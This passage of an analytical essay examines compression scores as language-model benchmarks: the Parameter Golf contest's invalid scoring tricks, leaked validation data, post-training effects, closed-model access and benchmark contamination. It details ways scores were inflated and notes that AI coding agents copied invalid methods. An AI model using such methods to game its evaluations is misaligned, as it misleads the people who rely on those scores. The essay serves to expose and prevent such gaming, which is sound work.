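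The final record was 1.0565. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's July 2026 analysis gives 1.058 because it covers pull requests up to 30 April, when the best valid entry scored 1.0576. They mention the later record, rounded to 1.057, but treat it as having missed the deadline. OpenAI's cutoff was actually 5 p.m. Pacific time on 1 May. Participants in an OpenAI organiser's audit thread, *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows* (cocohearts, 2026), note that the winning entry arrived 11 minutes before the cutoff. Its code was complete, but its results came later.

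The winner, who posts as codemath3000, filed six variants at the end and later closed five. Another participant objected that this amounted to choosing the best result after the deadline. codemath3000 replied that three of the closed variants depended on an earlier entry whose score others could not reproduce, and that a setting in the other two had turned out to be harmful. The organisers accepted the remaining variant.

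The objection matters because the winning margin was only 0.0011. In another entry, scores from three training runs had a standard deviation of 0.0013, so an average of three runs would vary by about 0.0007. If equally good variants varied by that much, the best of six would beat the average by about 0.0009 through luck alone, and the best of three by about 0.0006. The record may be a real improvement, but the margin alone is weak evidence of one.

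### Four rules for a valid score

The contest began without a complete set of rules for computing the score. Participants worked out four conditions while it was under way, which leon2k2k2k (2026), in *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, summarises as follows:

- **Causality:** the probability given to a token may depend only on the tokens before it.
- **Normalisation:** the probabilities of everything that could come next must add up to exactly 1.
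- **Score before update:** the program must score a piece of text before training on it.
- **Single pass:** the program must score each token exactly once.

A score that breaks these rules may not be a code length, in which case the entropy of the text does not limit how low it can go.

### Training on the test text

In test-time training, a program updates the model's weights during evaluation, using the test text. This is legitimate if the program scores each piece before training on it, as in prequential coding. If it trains first, its predictions depend on text the decoder doesn't have yet. In the earlier example of a coin that came up heads eight times, training first would mean using the final probability of 9/10 for every flip and reporting 1.22 bits instead of the valid 3.17.

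Some early entrants trained on the validation text before being scored on it. Ten passes over that text gained 0.059 bits per byte, according to *Parameter Golf — Experiment Lab*, a participant's log, which also records that the organisers banned the method. In the same log, an early entry that scored each piece of text before training on it gained 0.037. That figure may include other improvements, since Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe the first gains from valid test-time training as modest.

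The best entries eventually combined two kinds of update. For each document, the program added a small set of extra weights, which it reset at the end of the document. It scored the document one chunk at a time, adjusting the extra weights on each chunk after scoring it. After scoring a batch of documents, it also trained the main weights on that batch before continuing. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe this second step as adapting to the whole evaluation text before scoring it, which would have broken the rules. In leon2k2k2k's account, the program trained only on documents it had already scored, which fits better with the organisers' decision to accept the results.

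A score obtained this way is a valid code length, but it measures the model together with its method of learning from the test. Test-time training took up about 480 of the final entries' 600 seconds of evaluation. Comparing such an entry with a model whose weights stay fixed would not show which had learned more before the test.

A method called SLOT broke the rules less obviously. It left the main weights unchanged and adjusted a small set of extra numbers for each window of text. According to anthonymaio's *Return to the Competition*, the standard version fitted those numbers to the last 96 tokens of a window and then scored those same tokens. Another participant demonstrated the fault by changing one of the tokens to be predicted, which changed the predictions at other positions. In a valid program, changing a token can affect only the predictions that come after it. The corrected version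 fitted the numbers only to tokens it had already scored.

Some participants also wanted to score each token several times, at different stages of test-time training, and keep the lowest loss. Sarimsaljook (2026) defended this by comparing it with overlapping windows, where each token also receives several scores. But in an ordinary sliding window, the score kept is the one with the most preceding context, regardless of which token occurs, while picking the lowest loss requires knowing the token.

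A fair coin shows the difference. Suppose one pass always gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another always gives tails 0.9. Keeping the better score for each flip gives 0.152 bits per flip, although no code can average less than 1 bit per fair flip. The decoder would need to know which pass to use, and that information takes one bit per flip.

### Hints that depended on the answer

An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens earlier. Many participants combined one with their neural network, updating the counts as they scored the text. This is valid if the counts and the rule for using them depend only on earlier tokens.

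One popular implementation had separate helpers for tokens that start a word and tokens that continue one. It chose between them by looking up the token it was about to predict, so the choice revealed whether that token began a new word. If the network would otherwise have assigned equal probability to both possibilities, that information alone saved one bit.

Participants later removed the two faulty helpers and kept another that used a longer sequence of earlier tokens. The winning entry included this valid version. On the last day, a participant found that he had accidentally left the faulty helpers on. Turning them off worsened his score to 1.0570.

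### Probabilities that added up to more than 1

Some of the claimed scores were obviously impossible. OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026) lists submissions from 27 March with scores of 0.0881, 0.0165 and 0.00000035 bits per byte. At the last rate, the entire 151 MB of text would fit into 53 bits (less than seven bytes).

Several of these entries used hashed n-gram tables. Such a table has a limited number of slots, so unrelated sequences can share a slot and inflate each other's counts. AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, examined an entry that calculated the probability of the correct token as

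$$p = \frac{\text{count for that token} + 2\,p_{\text{network}}}{\text{count for the preceding context} + 2}$$

Suppose the program has seen a context 10 times, but collisions have given all 1,024 possible next tokens a count of 9. Whichever token comes next gets a probability of about 9/12, or 0.75, and is scored at only 0.4 bits. The probabilities of all the tokens add up to about 768. Dividing each count by the sum of all the counts instead gives each token a probability of about 1/1,024, which is scored at 10 bits.

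With the correct denominator, the entry's score rose from 0.3922 to 1.5134. The network alone scored 1.1474, so the n-gram table had made the predictions worse. The original author agreed that the whole gain came from collisions. The organisers disallowed hashed tables with this kind of fault.

A less obvious version appeared in April. Participants combined their networks with PPM-D, a traditional compression method that predicts each byte from the few bytes before it. The networks predicted whole tokens, so participants first had to convert token probabilities into byte probabilities. For a token of *n* bytes with probability *p*, they gave each byte a probability of $p^{1/n}$. Multiplying these *n* numbers gives *p*, so the total score was correct without PPM-D, and a simple check would not have revealed a fault.

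A report filed as pull request 1905 in OpenAI's repository, leon2k2k2k's *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, gives a small counterexample and credits the argument to another participant. Two two-byte tokens begin with "a" and each have a probability of 0.25. A one-byte token, "b", has a probability of 0.5. Under the conversion, the possible first bytes have a total probability of

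$$\underbrace{\sqrt{0.25} + \sqrt{0.25}}_{\text{“a”}} + \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{“b”}} = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5$$

The correct probability of "a" is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For any later byte, the correct method adds up the probabilities of the tokens that match the bytes so far and continue with that byte, then divides by the total probability of all tokens that match the bytes so far.

The report also includes a worked example for the token " today", with its leading space. The table gives the loss on each byte in nats, rounded to two decimal places.

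| Byte | Network, correct | Network, spread evenly | With PPM-D, spread evenly | With PPM-D, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| t | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| o | 2.39 | 1.48 | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| d | 4.94 | 1.48 | 1.58 | 5.01 |
| a | 0.00 | 1.48 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| y | 0.00 | 1.48 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | 8.85 | 8.85 | 4.86 | 9.02 |

The network gave almost all its probability to the space and, after "tod", to the final "ay". Spreading the loss evenly artificially added about 1.48 nats to each of these three easy bytes. PPM-D also gave them high probabilities, so the program gave it most of the weight there, which removed most of the added loss. With correct byte probabilities, the loss on these bytes was already close to zero, and adding PPM-D slightly increased the total.

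Across the validation text, the network alone scored 1.083. Adding PPM-D with the faulty conversion appeared to improve the score by 0.051, to 1.032, but adding it with the correct conversion worsened the score by 0.038, to 1.121.

The comparison shows that the submitted gain came from the scoring method. It does not prove that PPM-D can never help, because giving it no weight would restore the score of 1.083. The participants had used the faulty scores to choose when to trust PPM-D, and those settings were wrong for correct probabilities.

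Participants also disagreed about what the normalisation rule required. *Legality clarification*, a question to the organisers, pointed out that the rule referred to probabilities over a fixed set of tokens. Under that reading, a mixture of byte probabilities was not allowed. It also suggested that the mixtures might be valid if the rule applied to bytes, assuming the converted probabilities added up to 1. The counterexample shows that they did not, so the mixtures failed under both readings. A participant's note from 4 May described the question as still unresolved, but none of these mixtures set the final record.

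### Changing the text or its size

A program can follow all four rules and still be scored on a different text from everyone else's. In *Record: Custom Casefold Tokenizer*, mikeapedia converted the training and validation text to lower case before cutting it into tokens. This freed parts of the vocabulary that had held duplicates such as "the" and "The". The entry scored 1.0668, an improvement of 0.0116 over the same model without the change.

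Another participant estimated how much of this came from making the text easier to predict. If 5% of about 40 million tokens contain a capital, and removing the choice between upper and lower case saves one bit on each, the total saving is 2 million bits, or 0.013 bits per byte across 150 million bytes. That is slightly more than the reported gain. mikeapedia thought 0.004 to 0.010 was more realistic, because a model can often predict capitals from context, but even a saving in that range could explain a large part of the improvement.

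mikeapedia's main defence was that the standard tokenizer already discarded information. It turned "½" into "1/2", for example, and replaced line breaks with spaces. This was a fair criticism of the contest, whose scores were not strictly for lossless compression. But the standard changes applied to everyone, whereas lowercasing made one entry's test easier than the others'. Critics gave the extreme example of replacing every character with "a", which would make the text trivial to predict.

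The organisers ruled against lowercasing. A later tokenizer, CaseOps, kept the benefit of lowercasing but added markers to record the capitals. It turned "The NASA launched." into "TITLE the ALLCAPS nasa launched.", which a decoder could convert back. Its score was based on the byte count of the original text, and OpenAI accepted it.

Other entries counted the bytes incorrectly. andrewbaggio1 found that one claimed score of 0.9485 became 1.1289 with the correct count. Dividing the same number of bits by about 19% too many bytes would produce that difference. None of the four rules covers this error, because a program can produce valid probabilities and then divide by the wrong number.

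### The leaked validation text

On 30 April a valid entry set a record of 1.0576. Soon afterwards, other participants submitted scores of 1.047 and 1.043. These looked suspicious so late in the contest, though not absurd like the earlier claims, and their cause was unrelated to the scoring programs.

Many participants had copied a script for preparing data in the CaseOps format. By default, it reserved only the first 10,000 documents for validation and put the rest into the training data. The contest's validation set was the first 50,000, so 40,000 of its documents, or 80%, had gone into training. Most of the affected participants apparently hadn't noticed. The participant who scored 1.043 had found and fixed the error eight days earlier, but it was accidentally reintroduced the same day.

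The organisers disqualified the affected entries they identified. Training logs helped identify them, because data prepared with the faulty script had 1,499 files, while the clean version had 80. The scores alone would have been much weaker evidence that an entry was affected.

Exposure to 80% of the test text lowered the score by only about 0.015, or about 0.018 bits per byte when spread over the leaked documents. Such a small effect is to be expected if the model saw each document about once. It is still larger than the roughly 0.008 estimated earlier for inserting a single copy near the end of OLMo 2 1B's training, though the models and training were very different.

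Limited capacity is another possible reason. Bordt and colleagues found that contamination usually helped small models less than large ones, and these models were tiny. But a saving of 0.015 bits per byte over the whole validation set comes to only 2.3 million bits, less than 2% of what a 16 MB file can hold, so file size alone didn't prevent a larger saving. The model may have needed most of its capacity for patterns that helped with all the text, or it may not have trained on the leaked documents often enough to store more.

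The order of training could matter too. The leaked documents came first in the faulty dataset, so a program that read it in order would have trained on them early, and later training could have weakened their effect. A program that read the files in a different order might not have reached all the leaked documents in ten minutes.

The gap of 0.015 may also include improvements unrelated to the leak. Two other late entries are more closely matched. The winning entry used the same training program as an entry with leaked data, but it used clean data and more text to calibrate the rounding of its weights. It scored 1.0565, and the entry with leaked data had claimed 1.0567. The extra calibration may have made up for some of the leak's benefit, but the leak probably helped that entry only slightly. Someone could measure the leak's effect by training the same model on clean data and on data with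 the validation documents repeated different numbers of times.

### How invalid methods spread

Most participants who submitted entries mentioned using AI coding agents. OpenAI reports that the agents made it easier to try ideas and for inexperienced people to take part. But when an invalid submission had an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its method and developed it further. Many entries made small changes to the leading ones, so one fault could pass through a long series of submissions.

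OpenAI received hundreds of submissions on some days, too many for its staff to inspect by hand. It built a tool based on Codex, its coding agent, to flag submissions for human review. For the final audit, cocohearts used several Codex graders to check 192 pull requests, followed by a final check of their order.

The organisers still needed participants' help with that audit. They had initially included an entry trained on leaked data, and leon2k2k2k pointed out the 1,499 files in its log. Another participant's automated reviewer described AnirudhRahul's rerun as purely neural, with no n-gram table, even though the rerun was meant to test an n-gram method. The reviewer looked for familiar patterns in the code and missed this one. Participants found many of the contest's faults because they could read the code and run it again.

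### Did n-gram models help at all?

Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that the most useful technique in the contest was an n-gram method that falls back on shorter sequences when it has not seen a longer one. Among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10, those using it scored 0.080 better on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.10. In this group, the advantage of almost every other technique shrank close to zero.

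They excluded 48 scores below 0.9, which they suspected of benefiting from leaked validation text. But this cutoff did not remove the disputed PPM-D mixtures, which scored from 0.90 to 1.014. For example, ndokutovich's *Record: PR #1797 base + PPM-D byte mixture* reports 0.9019 with the mixture, just above the cutoff, and 1.0621 without it. Submissions with faulty n-gram tables could also score above the cutoff. One from the March list had a claimed score of 0.9581 and used the method that came out best in the analysis.

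The published figures show that the estimated gain must depend heavily on scores that OpenAI never accepted, many of which may have been invalid. All the submissions in the comparison scored below 1.10, so the average for those without the method was also below 1.10. If those with it did 0.080 better, their average was below 1.02, but the best score OpenAI accepted was 1.0565.

Two other methods with apparent gains, the PPM-D byte mixture and Gated DeltaNet (an alternative to the transformer), raise the same concern. A participant noted that one entry with a design related to Gated DeltaNet counted spaces twice, which turned a score of about 1.17 into 1.0167. Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that their method can't establish what caused an improvement and that participants reported most of the scores themselves.

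The winning entry still included a valid n-gram helper, so combining one with a neural network may bring a small benefit. leon2k2k2k argues that a large benefit is unlikely, because n-gram counts mostly help with repeated text that the network already predicts well. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to run accepted entries with and without the helper, using correctly normalised probabilities in both runs.

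### What the contest can tell us about large models

Faults in a scoring program do not depend on model size, so they would give a large model a false score too. A large model's score could also improve through test-time training, so evaluators need to say whether they kept its weights fixed.

However, participants were unusually free to introduce these faults because they could change the scoring program. In *Uncheatable Eval*, developers provide only the weights, so they cannot add a faulty n-gram table or divide by the wrong number of bytes. A score that a developer calculates itself and publishes without the code would be harder to check than any score in Parameter Golf.

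The small effect of the leak is weak evidence of what would happen with a large model. The contest's models were too small to store the whole validation set and had only ten minutes to learn from it. Morris and colleagues' estimate of capacity implies that a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 180 times as many bits as the validation set takes up when compressed at the winning rate. Its developer could also repeat the text many times during training.

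The contest also did not test whether better compression made the models more capable, because its leaderboard included no tasks. leon2k2k2k compared the baseline with a model close to the final record and found that the later model wrote more coherent continuations of web pages, but neither could multiply 15 by 13. Models this small fail most useful tasks, so the contest cannot show whether competing on a compression score would weaken the link between score and ability in models that can do those tasks.

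## Can chat models, reasoning models and closed systems be scored this way?

An evaluator can compute a compression score for any model with public weights, including a chat or reasoning model. But post-training usually worsens the score while making the model more useful, so the score is a poor measure of the finished product. Outsiders generally can't score the leading closed models, because the providers don't release the necessary probabilities. The proposed substitutes either need the same probabilities or measure something else.

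### Before and after post-training

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) scored models before and after post-training on about 80 million words of web pages, code, books, papers and encyclopedia articles. The last column gives the perplexities converted to code length.

| Model | Perplexity per word | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 9.86 | 3.30 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 13.91 | 3.80 |
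| Llama-2-13B, base | 8.77 | 3.13 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 9.80 | 3.29 |
| OLMo-2-7B, post-trained | 12.76 | 3.67 |
| OLMo-2-13B, base | 8.76 | 3.13 |

Post-training made Llama-2-7B's predictions worse by half a bit per word, about three times as much as nearly doubling the base model's size would have improved them. But the post-trained models predicted some features of dialogue better than their base versions did.

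*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) examined models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. These models had higher perplexity than their base versions on nine collections of text, including conversations with chat assistants. Some of the collections contained newly published news and papers, so the base models' advantage did not come only from memorised text. When the researchers trained both versions further on each kind of text, the RLHF models still tended to do worse.

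The researchers also checked whether RLHF had changed the order of the model's guesses or only their probabilities. They asked Llama 2 models for the last word of passages from LAMBADA and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one. After RLHF, the average count rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The share of words predicted exactly right fell from 68% to 57% for the smaller model, but only from 67.6% to 66.5% for the larger one. Rescaling the probabilities would therefore not fully restore the base model's score, because it doesn't change the order.

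### Predicting and acting

Li, Shi and colleagues argue that some of this loss is unavoidable. To predict documents, a model has to allow for everything a writer might plausibly do next, but it writes better long answers if it avoids continuations that it can't follow up well.

Post-training can greatly improve a model's behaviour while making its compression slightly worse. Suppose that one token in 1,000 of ordinary text would derail an answer. A model that samples from accurate probabilities has a 39% chance of producing at least one such token in a 500-token reply. If post-training cuts the probability of these tokens to one in a million, that chance falls to 0.05%, but the model then uses about 0.0085 more bits per token to encode ordinary text.

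The researchers' measurements fit this account. When RLHF models continued their own text, they gave their top choice a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, compared with well under 0.7 for base models. Across 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60% of them. The researchers interpret these phrases as a kind of outline that keeps a long answer coherent.

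More recent work also finds a conflict between the two goals. *zip2zip++* (2026), which tests a way of merging repeated tokens while a model runs, added a stage of training on raw text before instruction training. This improved compression of Wikipedia text from 0.729 bits per byte to between 0.708 and 0.727, depending on the run, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68% to between 61% and 64%. Longer instruction training recovered some of the accuracy but lost most of the compression gain. Each figure comes from a single run. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next, so newer methods of post-training have apparently not removed it.

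The conflict does not extend to every kind of prediction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer system will respond to an agent's commands. The model's prediction accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, and it also became better at carrying out tasks. In one example, the trained model correctly predicted that changing a mail server's settings would not be enough and chose a different fix. An agent needs to predict the consequences of its actions, which is a much narrower skill than predicting arbitrary documents.

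### Reasoning and agents

In a compression test, a model makes one pass over a fixed text. If the text contains "17 × 24 = 408", the model has to predict "408" without working it out first. A reasoning model may get much of its ability from the hundreds or thousands of tokens it generates before answering, but it generates none during the test.

An evaluator could let the model reason before each prediction. The score would still be a valid code length if the decoder could reproduce the same reasoning from the earlier text. But the July 2026 round of *Uncheatable Eval* has up to 25 million tokens, so 500 tokens of reasoning before each one would mean generating up to 12.5 billion tokens per model. It is also unclear how much the reasoning would improve predictions, because developers train reasoning models mainly to reach correct answers, not to guess the next word of a news story.

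Agents pose a further problem because they have to deal with the results of their own earlier steps, including mistakes, while a fixed text records steps someone else took. A model could predict a programmer's bug fix very well and still be unable to recover from its own bugs.

### What the interfaces return

A compression score needs the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies. People use closed models through a provider's interface, which returns text and sometimes log probabilities. OpenAI's and Google's chat interfaces can return log probabilities only for tokens the model generates, not for text the evaluator supplies.

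Even these are often unavailable. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that settings vary between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In the January 2026 thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* on the company's developer forum, a user obtained log probabilities from those models with reasoning turned off. Other GPT-5 models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", according to another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

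Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with OpenAI's software, but the September 2025 documentation lists the log probability setting as ignored. On Google's forum, a user in *Get logprobs at output token level* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash and seemingly every other model they tried rejected requests for log probabilities. Much of this evidence comes from individual users and concerns models older than the current flagships, so the details may have changed.

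Where an interface returns log probabilities, an evaluator could submit the text so far, ask for one more token, and look up the real next token among the listed alternatives. This would take a separate request for every token, and the interface lists only the most likely alternatives. Suppose that 5% of the real tokens are missing from the list, and that each would take between 10 and 15 bits to encode. The total would then be uncertain by 0.25 bits per token. If the model averages about 2 bits per token, that is around 12%, several times the gap between the best and second-best models in the July results.

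Public comparisons therefore leave out the strongest models. The largest of the 80 models that Tan and colleagues scored, Seed-OSS-36B, has 36.2 billion parameters and came seventh. Closed access only partly explains this, since some much larger models have public weights, such as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. But developers who publish weights do not always publish the base model. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* notes that the latest Qwen generations have no public base versions at the larger sizes.

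### Estimating a closed model's loss

Gwern, who proposed testing models on future Wikipedia edits, has also suggested using estimates of current models' pretraining loss as an especially robust and easily updated benchmark of general ability. When someone in the online discussion pointed to *Uncheatable Eval*, Gwern replied that it had not been updated since May 2024 and covered only open base models. Gwern wanted someone to revive it and add approximate estimates for chatbots and other models available only through an interface. Another participant doubted that the link between compression and ability would be as strong for agents, or for reasoning models that owe much of their ability to extra computation when they are used.

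The project has since published new rounds, but Uncheatable Eval still labels its leaderboard "Base Model". Gwern's comments did not describe a method for making the estimates, and the obvious candidates all have serious weaknesses:

- **Sampling:** An evaluator could ask a model to continue a text many times and count how often the real next token appears. Measuring a probability of one in 1,000 to within about 10% would take around 100,000 samples for that token alone.
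- **Model size:** The formula that Tan and colleagues fitted predicts a compression rate of about 5.8% for a model with a trillion parameters, compared with 6.5% for one with 36 billion. But their models typically miss the curve by 0.29 points, the formula has no data from models anywhere near that size, and providers often keep the size secret.
- **Benchmark results:** An evaluator could use the correlation between compression and task scores to work backwards from a model's task scores. The estimate would inherit any contamination in those benchmarks, so it could not serve as an independent check on them.

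Sampling would also measure the post-trained model, which may have a much higher loss on ordinary text than its base model. A developer can avoid all these difficulties by scoring its own base models on private text, but outsiders have to trust the result.

### Scoring only the correct answer

Another option is to give the model a question and count the bits it needs to encode the correct answer:

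$$\text{BPB}(a \mid q) = -\frac{1}{\text{bytes in } a} \sum_t \log_2 p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here *q* is the question and $a_t$ is token *t* of the answer *a*. Qin and colleagues used this score where their small models' accuracy was uninformative. The score can show progress long before accuracy does. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the model will still almost always answer wrongly, but the code length falls from about 10 bits to 6.6.

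Early in training, base models can't yet answer questions in the required form, which makes their benchmark results unstable, as Luan, Tian and colleagues describe in *BOSE*. Scoring a supplied answer also avoids this problem, because the model doesn't have to write one.

However, the method requires an answer key, which compression scores were meant to avoid. Someone has to write the questions and answers, and a model can memorise them. A short answer takes few bits to encode, so a leak that would barely affect the score on a long document could remove most of those bits. The score also penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. A model that would write "It's Paris" may give a low probability to a reference answer that begins with "Paris". For a reasoning model, the evaluator must either skip the reasoning, which removes much of the model's ability, or supply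 a reference solution that the model would not have written. The method also needs the probability of a supplied text, so it still can't score closed systems that don't provide it.

### Writing a program instead

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give a model a sequence of numbers and ask for the shortest Python program that prints it. They then run the program and compare its output with the original sequence. The evaluator needs only the model's written answer, not its probabilities, so the test works for closed models, and a reasoning model can think before it answers.

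For a sequence *x*, the main score is

$$\text{compression rate} = \frac{1 + \text{size of the encoded answer in bits}}{\text{size of } x \text{ in bits}}$$

If the program prints *x* exactly, the answer is the program, which the researchers compress with gzip for ordinary models. Otherwise, the answer is *x* itself. The extra bit records which one the decoder will receive. A correct program that compresses to 60 bytes would give a 128-byte sequence a compression rate of 47%.

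The researchers used a megabyte each of Wikipedia text, human DNA and three encodings of speech, usually in pieces of 128 bytes. They also used a megabyte of artificial sequences made by random programs. The table shows the percentage of correct programs and, in brackets, their average size relative to the gzipped sequence. A ratio above 1 means gzip did better.

| Model | Text | DNA | 16-bit audio | Artificial |
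|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 (3.17) | 24.8 (2.06) | 35.6 (1.66) | 33.3 (2.18) |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 (1.94) | 50.3 (1.73) | 69.5 (1.34) | 44.7 (1.65) |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 (0.56) |

The percentages for real data overstate what the general models could do. In a sample of correct programs that the researchers inspected, more than 95% of those for real data simply contained the input and printed it, compared with 20% of those for artificial sequences. Reasoning helped little. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote correct programs 57.2% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for GPT-4o. These general models date from 2024, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

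Yoran and colleagues write that the compression metric "cannot be gamed". The claim is strongest when models have memorised the test data. The decoder has only the program, not the model, so the program must contain everything needed to rebuild the sequence. The Wikipedia text comes from enwik9, which many models have probably seen, but memorising the text does not shorten a program that prints it. The researchers acknowledge that a model could still memorise useful programs. Running every program also rules out the impossible code lengths that appeared in Parameter Golf.

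The claim doesn't hold for the other two measures. A model that always printed its input would be 100% correct without finding any patterns. The average size counts only correct programs, so a model could improve it by writing incorrect programs for sequences that are hard to shorten.

Even the compression rate depends on what the rules leave uncounted. The leaderboard page, *The KoLMogorov-Test*, lets entrants supply their own decoder, which may include a library of helper functions. The decoder counts towards the total size, but Python's standard library does not. Programs may not use the internet, import arbitrary modules or call existing compressors other than gzip. In the page's example, an eight-byte sequence needs a 64-byte program and a 118-byte decoder, for a rate of 2,275%.

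But the page also lets entrants treat a decoder as negligible if it is under 100 KB and does not grow with the sequence. On a one-megabyte test, 100 KB could hold more than a quarter of the text, since gzip shrinks the text to 35.7% of its size. The leaderboard partly addresses this by also reporting the rate with the decoder included, and it requires that figure for its one-gigabyte tests. The organisers rerun an entry only if the entrant asks them to verify it.

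SeqCoder shows how much training for the test can raise part of the score. Researchers trained this model on a million artificial sequences paired with the programs that generated them, written in a small purpose-built language. It compressed new artificial sequences to 38% of their size, compared with 59% for gzip, but wrote almost no correct programs for real data. Much of the advantage over gzip came from an encoding designed for the same language. A smaller version's programs took up 59% of the original sequences' size when compressed with gzip and 526% as plain text.

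## Is a compression score harder to game than a task benchmark?

A compression score is harder to game than a fixed public benchmark if an independent evaluator collects the text after the models are released and scores them all with the same program. Its advantage is smaller over a benchmark whose questions are regularly replaced. Developers can still train on material that resembles either kind of test. A developer that calculates its own compression score has at least as much opportunity to mislead as one that reports its own benchmark results.

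### Four reasons to expect resistance

The case for compression scores rests on four premises:

- A model gets its best expected score by giving honest probabilities.
- Predicting many kinds of text well takes many kinds of ability.
- New tests cost little to make.
- The test has no prompts or graders to exploit.

Log loss rewards accurate probabilities on text a model has not seen, so unwarranted confidence worsens the score. Multiple-choice accuracy does not penalize guessing, and random guesses among four options are right about a quarter of the time. But developers can still improve log loss by choosing training data that resembles the test. If the test takes its news from the BBC, a developer can train heavily on BBC articles, and the model will predict them better. This is a real improvement in prediction, though perhaps a narrow one. An evaluator who suspects this can add another news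 source.

Tan and colleagues' scores for 80 models give the premise about breadth some support. The models' compression scores on scientific papers, code, encyclopedia articles, news and fiction had a correlation between 0.80 and 0.97 for every pair of text types. However, predicting all these texts may depend mostly on shallow knowledge. Most words in a news story can be predicted from grammar and familiar phrases, and few require a chain of reasoning. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* provides the best reply. A base model's perplexity before the study's shared fine-tuning predicted its task performance afterwards, and a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' scores. Average loss seems to reflect this general factor, even if it misses particular skills.

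New text is easy to collect, but task benchmarks can use new material too. *LiveBench* (2024) takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, papers and datasets, and a program marks the models' responses against objective answers. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, the organisers replace about a sixth of the questions each month.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, also automated question writing. Every six months, their system ArxivRoll builds a secret test from new arXiv papers, uses it once, then publishes it. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose sentences to fill gaps, or pick the passage that comes next. Model rankings on these three tasks correlated at 0.61 to 0.76 with those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous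 models' answers.

ArxivRoll weakens the argument that compression tests are uniquely easy to renew. Its task of picking the next passage resembles a compression test, since both reward a model for predicting the text that follows. A compression test still gets more information from the same papers because it scores every token. An evaluator can also replace all the text in a compression test at once, whereas about five-sixths of LiveBench's questions remain from earlier months after each update.

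Prompts and graders are a weakness of task benchmarks. LiveBench's developers acknowledge that some prompt types favour certain model families. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws unseen tests from a private bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions, but a language model marks the answers, and its marks agree with those of human experts only 90% of the time. A developer who learned which kinds of answers the grading model scores highly could exploit the disagreements.

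A compression test uses a scoring program instead of a judge, and that program can contain errors. Participants in Parameter Golf obtained impossible scores from faulty scoring programs. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using one published program for every model and decompressing some of the text to check the results. Developers still supply the tokenizer, so evaluators also have to confirm that the tokens restore the original text exactly.

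### Five methods of attack

The table compares the two kinds of test, assuming that the compression test uses newly published text.

| Method | Task benchmark | Compression score |
|---|---|---|
| Training on leaked test items | Raises scores on old questions; new questions limit it | New text prevents it, apart from copies of older material |
| Training on the style of the test | Has large effects, even with new questions | Probably works if developers know the sources |
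| Choosing the best of many private variants | Works well when scores are noisy | Gains little, and nothing lasting if the text postdates the models |
| Exploiting the scoring code | Depends on the grader; accuracy cannot exceed 100% | Can produce huge false gains if developers control the code |
| Selective reporting | Easy when developers can withhold results | Easy for closed models, hard for models with public weights |

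Leaked questions can raise a benchmark score without changing the ranking much. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested 47 public models on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of them. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. Across 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, the models' rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

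Xiao and Cheng checked that the method could detect cheating by applying it to Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One fell 17 places on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K when scored on paraphrased questions. Across 188 combinations of public model and benchmark, they found only three clear cases of an unusual advantage on the original questions. The largest was about 16 percentage points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

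The method cannot detect contamination that helps every model equally, so the study is better evidence about rankings than about the absolute scores in its title. The study also used models from 2024 or earlier, and a developer could evade the method by training on paraphrases as well.

A compression ranking may be easier to disturb than a task benchmark ranking. In Xiao and Cheng's simulation, the ranking changed little until half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 percentage points on half the questions. On the July 2026 compression leaderboard, memorising less than 1% of the test text could have moved a model past two others. Compression tests therefore depend more on new text.

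Liang and colleagues look for leaks by comparing a model's score on a public benchmark, *P*, with its score on a secret one in the same field, *S*. For a single pair of tests, their "rugged score" is

$$\text{rugged score} = \frac{2(P - S)}{P + S}$$

A model that scored 80% on the public test and 40% on the secret one would get 0.67. The secret test may be harder, so this figure is mainly useful for comparing models that took the same two tests.

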